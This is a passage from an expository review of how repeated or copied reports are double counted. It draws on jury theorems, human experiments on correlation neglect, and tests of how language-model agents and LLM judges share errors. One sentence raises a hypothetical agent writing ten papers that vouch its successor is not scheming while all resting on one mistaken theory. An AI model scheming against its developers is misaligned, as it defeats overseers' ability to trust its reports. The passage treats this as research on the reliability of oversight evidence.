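| 10 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

A less likely answer doesn't always end up more credible when witnesses agree on it. Agreement on one of ten lorries leaves the reader less confident than agreement on one of two, because each lorry was less likely to be the culprit at the start. With a hundred or more lorries, a chance match is improbable enough to outweigh that low starting probability. These results also depend on guesses being spread evenly. If people who saw nothing tend to name the largest lorry, two of them will often agree on it.

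Philosophers have disagreed about how to model this kind of support. Olsson used a probabilistic model of the witnesses to criticise parts of L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroborating testimony. Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002), in *Too odd (not) to be true*, revised the model and defended Cohen. Olsson accepted that some revisions were significant improvements but rejected the defence. The results in the table illustrate why the choice of model matters, since they depend on how often witnesses guess, how they guess and whether they might have copied.

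Even a slight suspicion of copying removes most of the benefit of agreement. If one witness copied the other, their answers are certain to match, while independent witnesses would name the same one of a hundred lorries only about 5% of the time. If the chance of copying was 10% beforehand, a match raises it to 69%. The chance that they named the right lorry is then 41%, compared with 87% if copying were ruled out. Making the detail rarer no longer helps, because it also makes copying a more likely explanation for the match.

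Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If the reader later learns that lorry 62 was leaking, the probability of copying given the match is 35%. If it turns out that another lorry was leaking, the probability is 93%, because independent witnesses have a common reason to give the right answer but would seldom choose the same wrong one. Even then, the witnesses may not have copied each other. They may both have read the same misprinted cargo list, for example, in which case their reports would still share a source.

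### Many jurors, one body of evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group. If every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries rarely meet the independence condition. Jurors all hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits rather than investigating the crime separately, and this shared evidence can mislead even a perfect reasoner, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

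In their model, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. The votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, but not once only the truth is fixed. Dietrich and List define an ideal vote as the one that a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast, and assume that each juror is more likely than not to match it. Let q be the probability that the ideal vote is correct, and M the probability that most jurors match it. For an odd number of jurors, the majority is right with probability

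qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

The majority can be right by reading sound evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reads the evidence correctly (M) approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is sound (q). Adding jurors reduces the risk of misreading the evidence, but it can't correct evidence that is misleading.

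Suppose all jurors see the same evidence, which points to the truth 90% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is right 66% of the time, a majority of 11 about 84%, and a majority of 101 about 90%, which is the limit. If each juror had separate evidence and was still right 66% of the time, a majority of 11 would be right about 87% of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99.9%. The difference is easy to miss in small juries because the two kinds perform similarly.

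The dependence between votes is clear to an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit. The evidence is then almost certainly misleading, and in this example the chance that the eleventh juror will also be wrong rises from 34% to 70%. If the votes were independent, it would stay at 34%.

Earlier models allowed for opinion leaders who sway other jurors. Dietrich and List point out that large majorities in those models still approach certainty, only more slowly, as long as the votes are not too highly correlated. When jurors share a body of evidence, that lowers the level of certainty they can approach. In this example, with even prior odds, a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury makes guilt 90% likely. If proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial requires 95%, a jury of any size would fall short.

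Barnett's chicken experts are a special case of the same model. They never misapply their method, so M is 1 with a single expert, and that expert's testimony alone reaches the 90% limit. Going beyond the limit requires new evidence. If two very large juries each considered a separate body of evidence that was 90% reliable, and both found the defendant guilty, the odds of guilt would be 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

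### What people should do when they repeat a claim

Some people deliberately fake independent agreement. When the United Nations first held its periodic reviews of countries' human rights records, some governments set up and funded organisations that sent in many reports, a lot of them identical. Bots, automated accounts that often pose as people, make this much cheaper. Political theorists have proposed several norms to help listeners avoid double counting.

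Under the mildest norm, speakers would say when they are repeating a claim, who they got it from and why they are repeating it. Tracing a claim through every earlier source would become unmanageable, because each round of conversation adds more sources to remember. In a practical version, speakers would name only their source and that source's source. They have some incentive to comply, since listeners want to know whether they are hearing anything new. But this would not reveal an original source three steps back, and anyone running a network of bots has a strong reason to lie.

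A stricter norm would require politicians, journalists and others with large audiences to look into the origin of a claim before repeating it. Platforms could also remove bots, disable reposting, or show what share of an account's posts are reposts. The most drastic proposal is to delete copied claims even when they are true, on the grounds that they mislead people about how much support a claim has. That restricts free speech, and banning the people who repeat claims would exclude them from public debate.

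Listeners lose no evidence by ignoring a bot that repeats a message whether or not it is true, because its Bayes factor is 1. They may lose a good deal by ignoring a person's repost. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time, and three people separately check one of its claims, using the check that passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If all three repost the claim, and only because it passed, their reposts together raise its probability to 98%, while a listener who ignores all reposts stays at 70%.

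Defenders of the stricter measures reply that most reposts are impulsive, because platforms reward speed over reflection. That may well be true on average, but a count of reposts doesn't distinguish someone who passes on only carefully checked claims from someone who passes on everything. Disabling the repost button could also backfire, because a repost shows where the claim came from, whereas people who retype it may leave that out, and their copies will be harder to recognise.

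Asking people why they are repeating a claim avoids much of this loss. Someone who writes "the ferry company's site says the sailing is cancelled, and I rang the harbour to make sure" has named both the original report and the extra check. A reader who has already seen the company's notice can give weight to the phone call without counting the notice twice.

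## How people weigh repeated claims

A reader who knows exactly how several reports overlap can, in principle, avoid counting the same evidence twice. Whether people do this depends heavily on the task. In some experiments they discount copies almost completely, while in others they give four articles based on one source as much weight as four based on different sources.

### Estimates that share a source

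Economists call the failure to allow for overlap between reports "correlation neglect". *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) measured it with a task that has a correct answer. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average.

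One group saw the four estimates, and the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Everyone read a full explanation of the process and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9, and the same steps recover the other two. The best answer for both groups was therefore 7.75, the average of the four original estimates. Averaging the numbers the second group saw gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

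The container held 10 items in that round, so double counting happened to bring people closer to the truth. Double counting makes estimates less reliable without pushing them in a consistent direction. Averaging the overlapping numbers gives an answer about as precise as the average of 2.3 independent estimates, even though participants could recover four from the information on the screen. With standard pay, the second group earned about €2.70 less than the first, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

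Enke and Zimmermann scored the degree of double counting with a number χ, defined by

answer = m + (3/8) × χ × (a − r),

where m is the average of all four original estimates, a is A's estimate and r is the average of the other three. A score of 0 is the correct answer, and a score of 1 is full double counting. The table gives the median score in several versions of the task, each with 46 or 47 participants.

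| Version of the task | Median χ |
|---|---|
| Four separate estimates | 0.05 |
| Overlapping estimates | 0.68 |
| Overlapping estimates, triple pay | 0.65 |
| Two computers, two messages | 0.00 |
| Two computers, four messages | 0.25 |
| Some rounds overlapping, others separate | 0.02 |
| Overlapping estimates, with a hint | 0.09 |

Tripling the pay made people spend longer on the task but didn't improve their answers. Double counting disappeared with only two computers and two messages, though this version was very easy because one of the messages was the correct answer. Adding two redundant messages brought some of it back, even though the problem required no extra arithmetic.

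The last two rows are the best evidence about what went wrong. People who met both kinds of round, or who got a hint to think about what the averages implied, made almost no error. They could evidently do the arithmetic, so the main difficulty was noticing the overlap or seeing that it mattered. Nearly all participants also corrected the numbers when Enke and Zimmermann multiplied three of the four separate estimates by 1.5 and told them so.

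Most people in the overlapping condition corrected either almost fully or hardly at all, a split that the medians do not show. The size of the effect also varied between versions. The median was 0.24 when participants could read the instructions at their own pace and 0.39 in a version with several changes to the set-up.

### Several articles that cite one expert

News articles rarely come with an exact account of how they overlap. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) wrote four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not, each citing an expert. For each of five experiments, they recruited 240 US residents online and divided them into three groups of 80.

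In the first experiment, one group read all five articles, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five, except that the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

Agreement was 15 points higher among people who read four optimistic experts than among those who read two articles, and 13 points higher among people who read one optimistic expert four times. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Yousif and colleagues call this effect the illusion of consensus. The result was the same among people who later identified every expert correctly, so inattention doesn't explain the effect.

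| Claim and materials | Gain from four sources | Gain from one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, news articles | 15 | 13 |
| Swedish tax policy, student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after recalling the sources | 14 | 11 |
| A bear on a school campus, news articles | 23 | 4 |

Yousif and colleagues used the student essays to test whether readers were trusting journalists to have vetted the expert. Students couldn't be expected to do that, yet the illusion persisted. In another experiment, they first asked whether articles that agreed were more believable when they had different sources or the same source. Half the participants chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Among those who preferred different sources, four experts raised agreement by 20 points and one expert by 14. The gap was not significant, but the comparison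 involved only about 80 people, so it can't rule out some discounting of the repeated source.

In the bear example, by contrast, readers gave four articles quoting the same student little more weight than a single article. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly.

Part of the difference may also come from how the sources got their evidence. Four students who each saw a bear made separate observations, whereas four economists may well have studied the same official statistics. A reader who assumed this would be right to give the economists' agreement less weight. A reader might also infer that writers keep citing one economist because that economist is especially good. The experiment doesn't settle how much weight these considerations deserve, so there is no exact correct answer to compare with people's ratings.

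### More than four repetitions

In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people mock social media posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops. Participants first saw one post in favour and one against, then three batches of three posts in favour. At the start and after each batch, they rated their confidence that the crops were a good idea. One group saw posts that each cited a new expert, while the other saw the same expert cited in all ten favourable posts, though the wording and outlet changed.

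The first batch raised confidence by similar amounts in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. The first experiment's analysis included 132 people. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts that mostly opposed the crops, showed the same pattern. The Bayes factors in favour of confidence changing differently in the two groups were about 7 in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

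People in these experiments could tell the two kinds of agreement apart, but they still counted the same opinion more than once. If the outlets were only passing on the expert's opinion, none of the nine later posts should have raised confidence. The first three raised it about as much as three new experts did, and the rest did not undo the increase. The samples may have been unusually attentive, because the researchers excluded people who failed checks on which experts they had seen. In the group with one repeated expert, for example, they dropped anyone who selected more than two names. Both experiments also used only one topic.

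Averages may again hide large differences between people. In a study by Alister and colleagues, which Connor Desai and colleagues summarise, independent sources were slightly more persuasive overall, but only 23% of participants consistently favoured them.

Some people value independence when choosing a source but don't use it when updating their beliefs. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. The first expert, Eric, reported arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. They generally preferred Jimmy, except when Robert and Jimmy both worked for different companies from Eric and examined different evidence.

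When participants read the reports, however, Jimmy's changed their belief in arson by about as much as Robert's. The design may have hidden a difference, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine not having seen it. In some versions, Robert's report could also add a good deal of evidence rather than just repeat Eric's, because Robert inspected the electrical wiring while Eric had examined an oily rag.

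### Familiar statements and agreeing witnesses

A person can come to believe a repeated claim without considering how many people support it. Statements tend to seem truer when people have encountered them before, even without a source, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This differs from treating agreement as evidence, where a reader reasons that several people are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The two processes are easy to confuse because when four people make a claim, the reader has usually encountered it four times.

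*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (Pillai and Fazio, 2024) tested the effects of varied wording and varied sources, separately and together, in three experiments with 718 people in total. Participants saw each news headline three times while rating how interesting it was, then judged the truth of these headlines and some new ones on a six-point scale. The first experiment compared identical wording with paraphrases. The second kept the wording fixed and showed a photograph of whoever had shared the headline, either the same person each time or three different people. The third compared one person repeating the same words with three people who each used their own wording.

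In the third experiment, the average truth rating was 3.64 for new headlines, 3.81 for those that one person repeated and 3.82 for those that three people shared. In the other experiments, repetition also raised belief by a similar amount whatever the wording or number of sharers. Bayes factors of 8 to 12 favoured no difference between the kinds of repetition. The effect was small, at most a fifth of a point, and all the headlines were true.

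These results fit the idea that ease of processing raises belief, but they are weaker evidence that people disregard the number of sources they know about. Participants poorly remembered who had shared what. In the second experiment, they estimated on average that 1.9 people had shared a headline when one person had, and 2.1 when three had. They also may not have regarded sharing as testimony. When asked in the third experiment why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% of participants mentioned belief or accuracy.

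In 2012, Foster and colleagues ran a similar test with witness reports of a crime. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the design in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase …*. Participants watched a film of an electrician stealing from a client's house, then read three reports attributed to either one witness or three. Misleading details, such as the wrong colour for a cap, appeared in either one report or all three. On a later memory test, repeated details misled people more, but the number of witnesses made no difference.

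The number of witnesses also made no difference to people who had never seen the film and only rated their confidence in each claim. Their results are closer to a test of testimony, because the reports were their only evidence. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues summarized the findings in their paper's title, which begins *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*.

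One possible objection is that readers hardly noticed the labels. O'Donnell and colleagues repeated the test, first with written reports and 267 students, then with videos in which the witnesses looked and sounded different. The number of witnesses had no detectable effect in either experiment. The researchers had planned the first for only a 50% chance of detecting a small effect, but a pooled analysis that included Foster's data also found none. An older study by Mitchell and Zaragoza found that repeated misinformation was more misleading when it came in print, on audiotape and on video than when it came in one medium, but this may reflect the variety of media rather than the number of sources.

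People can be equally confident in one witness and in several, but for different reasons. Foster's thesis, *The Consistency of Repeated Witness Testimony …*, proposes that people take a lone witness's repetition as consistency and several witnesses' agreement as consensus, and trust claims more in both cases. In one experiment, participants read reports with some inconsistencies, and half received a warning about the accuracy of the inconsistent reports. The warning reduced confidence in claims repeated by one witness, but not in claims made by several. Participants had therefore registered the number of witnesses, but it affected their confidence only when they had a reason to doubt the reports.

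### What a fair comparison with models needs

These results don't provide a single human score for judging language models. The 13-point gain that Yousif and colleagues measured can't be compared with the shift Schuster and colleagues found when they showed models a repeated table, because the people rated their agreement with a forecast, while the models chose between conflicting facts. A direct comparison would require people and models to read the same reports, answer the same question and use the same scale.

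People and models would also need the same knowledge of how the reports depend on one another. Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew the exact process that generated the reports, while Pillai and Fazio's had to remember who had shared dozens of headlines. A model with all the reports in its prompt can refer back to the source names when it answers, so the closest comparison is with people who can also look back. The instructions should state whether each author checked the claim or repeated it without checking. Otherwise, people and models might give different answers only because they make different assumptions about journalists.

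Double counting almost vanished when Enke and Zimmermann's participants saw both overlapping and separate estimates, so a model shown both in one conversation gets a hint that most participants did not have. If the human results come from people who saw only one version, researchers should test the model on each version in a fresh conversation. New materials would also help, since the published experiments and their explanations may be in the model's training data.

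A comparison between models and people should include the spread of answers. A model that scored 0.68 in every round of the container task would match the median participant, but relatively few participants behaved that way, because most either corrected for the overlap or ignored it.

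## One document reported by thirty-two agents

Enke and Zimmermann could measure double counting because they built the overlap into the numbers. Bara first worked out in theory how much reports written by AI agents can be worth, then applied the same approach to them.

### A report that adds nothing

Let Θ (theta) stand for the unknown fact, R for the reports a reader already has, and Z for one more report. The new report adds nothing when

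I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much Z reduces the reader's uncertainty about Θ, on average, once the reader has R. In words, a reader who has already taken the earlier reports fully into account learns nothing about the fact from the new one. The posterior stays the same whatever Z turns out to be:

P(Θ | R, Z) = P(Θ | R).

Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil extension. The name comes from the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. An epistemic Sybil multiplies the apparent evidence, even when no one intends to deceive.

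The definition depends on what the reader already has, not on wording. A copied message is as useful as the original unless the reader has already seen the original, in which case the copy adds nothing.

A second report on the same document can add information that the first left out. But the reports drawn from a document can't together contain more information about Θ than the document itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal never adds information about what caused it.

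The limit applies only if the reports draw on nothing but the document, and a language model can also draw on its training. Suppose someone asks a model to paraphrase a report that a ferry left at 11:40, and the model learned in training from a timetable that the ferry leaves at 11:30. If the model changes the time to 11:30, its paraphrase contains evidence from the timetable that the report lacked.

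### Two identical reports, two right answers

A reader who knew that a report was a copy could ignore it, but Bara proves that the reports alone don't always contain enough information to identify the copies.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reports both assert it. The reader knows that each report, taken alone, is right with probability p, which is greater than one half. If the second report is a copy of the first, the claim has probability

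q₁ = p.

If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule gives the higher probability

q₂ = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

A rule that sees only the reports gets the same input in both cases, so it must return the same answer, q. The two right answers differ by

D = q₂ − q₁ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / [p² + (1 − p)²],

and any q is at least D/2 away from one of them. So no such rule can be right in both cases. Choosing q at random doesn't help either, because the average distances from the two right answers still add up to at least D.

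At p = 0.7, the right answers are 0.700 and 0.845, so the rule must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of the two cases. Answering 0.772 in both cases keeps the error to that minimum. For two reports, the unavoidable error peaks at 0.075, when p is about 0.74, but it grows with the number of reports. If ten reports agree, the right answer is 0.70 when nine are copies and 0.9998 when none are, so a rule that can't distinguish these cases must be wrong by at least about 0.15 in one of them.

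A reader who doesn't know where the reports came from, and initially thinks copying and independence equally likely, should answer 0.753 when the two reports agree. This is the correct probability given what the reader knows, although someone who knew the reports' origin could do better. The theorem rules out a rule that, using only the reports, ignores every copy and also gives independent reports their full weight.

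Each report in the proof is also just a yes or a no, while real reports contain details that may point to copying, such as a shared misprint. Bara accepts that similarity can be useful evidence of a common origin, but denies that it can reliably identify one in every case.

### The effective number of reports

Treating all reports on one document as a single report would be the opposite mistake. If 32 people skim a long memo, they will make different errors, so their average reading will usually be closer to the memo's content than one person's.

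Bara models this with a document whose figure, E, is the true value plus an error. Each report gives E plus a reading error of its own:

E = Θ + ε, and Rᵢ = E + ηᵢ.

The document's error ε has variance σ², and each agent's reading error ηᵢ has variance ν². Variance is the average squared error when errors average zero. All the errors are independent and follow bell curves. The agents resemble Dietrich and List's jurors, who all heard the same evidence.

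The average of m reports contains the document's error in full, because every report shares it, but the reading errors partly cancel. The variance of the average is therefore

σ² + ν²/m.

If the reports came from separate documents, each would still have a variance of σ² + ν², and the average of n of them would have a variance of (σ² + ν²)/n. The effective number of reports is the n that makes these two variances equal:

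n = (σ² + ν²) / (σ² + ν²/m) = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)], where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Here ρ is the share of a report's variance that comes from the document, and it equals the correlation between the errors of any two reports. When ρ is 0, m reports count as m independent reports, and when ρ is 1, they count as one. For values in between, the effective number of independent reports rises with m but never exceeds 1/ρ.

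Kish used the formula for survey samples in 1965, and Shao and colleagues credit its use for dependent sources to Clemen and Winkler (1985). It is exact when errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated. For other kinds of evidence, including yes-or-no reports, it is at best an approximation.

### Thirty-two readings of an invented company's memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The model was given short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data. Each memo gave one business unit's revenue directly, a second unit's as a percentage of the first, and a third unit's as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to calculate the total. For example, a memo might put hardware at 200, services at 60% of hardware,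 and licences at 20% above last quarter's 150, for a total of 500.

The company's true revenue differed from the memo's total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The model's report could be wrong because the memo was wrong, because the model had miscalculated, or for both reasons.

Bara first used 100 companies to estimate how large these errors were. The memos' own errors had a variance of about 2,519 and the model's reading errors about 5,108, which gives a ρ of 0.33. If the reading errors are independent, 32 reports on one memo are worth

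32 / (1 + 0.33 × 31) ≈ 2.85

independent reports, and no number of reports could be worth more than about three.

This figure depends on how well the model does arithmetic. The small model's reading errors were larger than the memos' errors, so each of its reports had about three times the variance of the memo's total. Many readings could at best recover that total, which was worth about three of the small model's reports. A more capable model that never miscalculated would return the same total 32 times, so its 32 reports would be worth only one, though that one would be as accurate as three from the small model.

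The main experiment used 300 other companies. Bara pooled between 1 and 32 reports on a single memo using two formulas, one that treated every report as independent and one that accounted for the shared memo. Each formula produced a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true revenue.

Under the independence assumption, the 95% interval's coverage fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. A single report had a variance of about 7,718 around the true revenue. If 32 such reports were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 15.5, and the 95% interval would extend about 30 on either side. The average's actual error had a standard deviation of about 87, so most of the intervals did not contain the true revenue.

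A second test kept the number of reports at 16 and changed the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 with the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 with the formula that allowed for sharing. With 16 memos, each with its own error, coverage was 0.927 with both formulas, so assuming independence did not lower coverage when the reports had separate sources.

### The same mistake, again and again

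The formula that allowed for the shared memo did much better, but its coverage still dropped as low as 0.850. It assumed that the model made a new error each time it read a memo. On that assumption, the error variance should have fallen from 7,627 for one report to 2,678 for the average of 32. It actually fell from 9,177 to 7,510, so the other 31 readings reduced it by only about 18%.

The model tended to make the same mistake whenever it read the same memo. Bara describes this with a number γ (gamma), the correlation between the reading errors of two reports on one memo. The first 100 companies gave an estimate of 0.719. That part of the reading error acts like an error in the memo, because averaging can't remove it. The correlation between two reports' total errors is then

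(σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²) ≈ 0.81,

and the effective number of reports is much smaller.

| Reports on one memo | Effective number, independent reading errors | Effective number, γ = 0.719 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

A formula that included this correlation had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara decided to test it only after seeing the simpler formula fail, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. But the estimate of γ came entirely from other companies, so it is unlikely that the improvement comes only from fitting the formula to the test.

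Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Two models that choose at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher agreement between some pairs. On one set of benchmark results, two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones may reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing answers.

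Developers often use several models as judges of other systems' output. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. The formula above would make these ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. This is a rough guide, because errors that most judges share affect a vote differently from errors concentrated in a few of them. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

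Asking one model the same question many times has a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the winning answer approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. More votes remove random variation, but they don't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

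Shared errors matter particularly when AI agents do safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If all ten papers rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, scheming is much more likely than ten independent papers would suggest.

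### A filter that follows the wording

A system without records of where reports came from might try to find copies by comparing their texts. Bara tested a filter that turned each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped reports with similar lists, and counted each group as one report.

The test used 200 companies and four reports at a time, in a two-by-two design. The four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos, and their explanations used either similar or dissimilar wording. After the model had produced its estimates, Bara set the wording by replacing its explanations with prepared text. The estimates stayed the same, so any difference between the similar and dissimilar versions had to come from the wording.

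Dissimilar wording raised the average number of groups the filter found by 1.43. Going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The filter's count therefore depended on how the reports were written and hardly at all on where they came from. When reports on one memo had dissimilar explanations, the filter counted them as more separate evidence than when the explanations were similar, and coverage fell by 12.5 percentage points.

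Making the filter stricter or more lenient didn't help. A lenient filter merged reports from different memos because they were worded alike, and a strict one separated reports on the same memo because they were worded differently. At every setting, the rate of at least one of these two errors was 84.6% or higher.

This result is less surprising given the design. The prepared text described the general structure of the task and left out what each report said, so it couldn't reveal which memo a report came from. Real explanations would often quote the memo's figures, which a filter could use to recognise a shared source. An earlier version of the experiment asked the model to write in different styles, but this changed its accuracy as well as its wording. Bara calls the final version a deliberately artificial stress test. It shows that a text filter can fail badly, but doesn't measure how often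 one would fail on ordinary reports.

Provenance records would avoid this confusion but have other weaknesses. Two surveys with separate records may have sampled the same unrepresentative population. People can falsify records, and even an authentic record doesn't make the original observation true. A system that knows how reliable several estimates are, but not how they are correlated, can combine them using covariance intersection, which engineers developed for sensor readings. This method avoids overconfidence whatever the correlation is, but wastes information if the estimates are independent.

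### When a language model does the pooling

In all of these experiments, the language model only wrote the reports. Mathematical formulas combined them, and one that Bara chose for comparison assumed the reports were independent. The fall in coverage to 0.263 therefore measures the effect of double counting, but it isn't evidence that a language model reading the same 32 reports would double count them. The experiments also used one small model and one kind of memo, and didn't test what happens when agents pass a report along a chain.

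In *Copies or Sources?* (October 2026), Gao, Li and colleagues had language models do the pooling. Shao and colleagues describe a design that compared the models' answers with the exact posterior for independent sensors, in which copies should have no weight. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) report in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* that the models counted a restated copy as a fraction of a new observation unless instructed otherwise in the prompt.

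That is better than full double counting, but the fractions can add up. Suppose a reader counts each copy as a quarter of a report. An original report with 70% accuracy, plus nine copies, would then count as 3.25 reports, and with even prior odds the reader would give the claim a probability of 94% instead of 70%. This assumes that the ninth copy counts as much as the first, which may not be true of language models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, agreeing messages had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and most models discounted exact repetitions especially strongly.

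Telling models about sources also makes them give slightly less weight to distinct documents, which should count in full. Shao and colleagues report that, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, statements about where documents came from reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). A claim that would otherwise have a probability of 84.5% would drop to between 82.9% and 84.0%.

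A system can also group the reports by source before the model sees them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* tested software that removed repeated content within each group of records and limited how much any group could contribute. It then introduced grouping mistakes for six public models. Wrongly splitting a group without changing its content added 10–33 percentage points to the measured weight of the evidence, while wrongly merging separate groups removed 9–32. A system that misidentifies sources can therefore lead a model to give evidence too much or too little weight.

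Siboni and colleagues tested a different remedy in groups of agents that exchange messages. Every agent started with the same shared facts, which either favoured a wrong answer or were too few to settle the question. The other facts needed for the right answer were divided among the agents, with each fact given to only one of them. With 64 agents, a shared fact could arrive in an agent's inbox about 41 times.

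The researchers addressed this with a program that forwarded each original fact at most once per round, and only to agents that didn't already have it. With this program, a small Qwen model stayed 80–86% accurate on one benchmark as the group grew from 4 to 64 agents. When the researchers let all repeated facts through, the two main models' accuracy fell to 42–53% in groups of 16 and 32.

Ordinary message passing was even less accurate, at 6–16% for seven open models in groups of 16. But ordinary messages also contained the senders' reasoning and answers. Adding these to the program's output cut accuracy from 88% to 44% for one model and to 54% for another, so repeated evidence explains only part of the difference.

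Siboni and colleagues also tested single models without group discussion. Repeating each shared fact eight times in the prompt made both main models less accurate on two of the benchmarks. The models may have taken the repetitions as additional support for the wrong answer or overlooked the decisive facts in a longer prompt, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

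## Repeated arguments among retrieved documents

A model that searches the web for whether nuclear power is renewable will find passages on both sides, usually with nothing to show which of them share a source. To study this situation, Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents, about nine per question. Naphade searched for both the positive and the negative claim and kept the most relevant paragraph from each page. Web addresses and publication dates were left out, so the models could judge the paragraphs only by their wording.

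### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Naphade first asked four models each question without documents, then gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its answer. In one condition these were different web passages, and in the other they were a GPT-4o model's rewordings of a single passage. The table gives results for 200 randomly chosen questions. The last two columns average only cases where the answer flipped.

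| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did, but took more passages on average. Both can be true because the paraphrase average includes more of the answers that are hard to flip. Suppose paraphrases flipped as many of DeepSeek's answers as distinct documents did, just as quickly, and then flipped another 8.9% after an average of 5.7 passages. The paraphrase average would rise from 1.52 to 2.01 passages, as in the table. The averages alone therefore don't establish that distinct documents work faster.

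Naphade also tracked how the flip rate changed as documents were added. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents produced a higher flip rate than paraphrases when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases produced a higher rate when there were more. Diversity can't explain the difference with one document, because nothing has been repeated yet. The rewording may have weakened the passage. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found that small models' accuracy was 2–6 percentage points lower with one reworded document than with the original.

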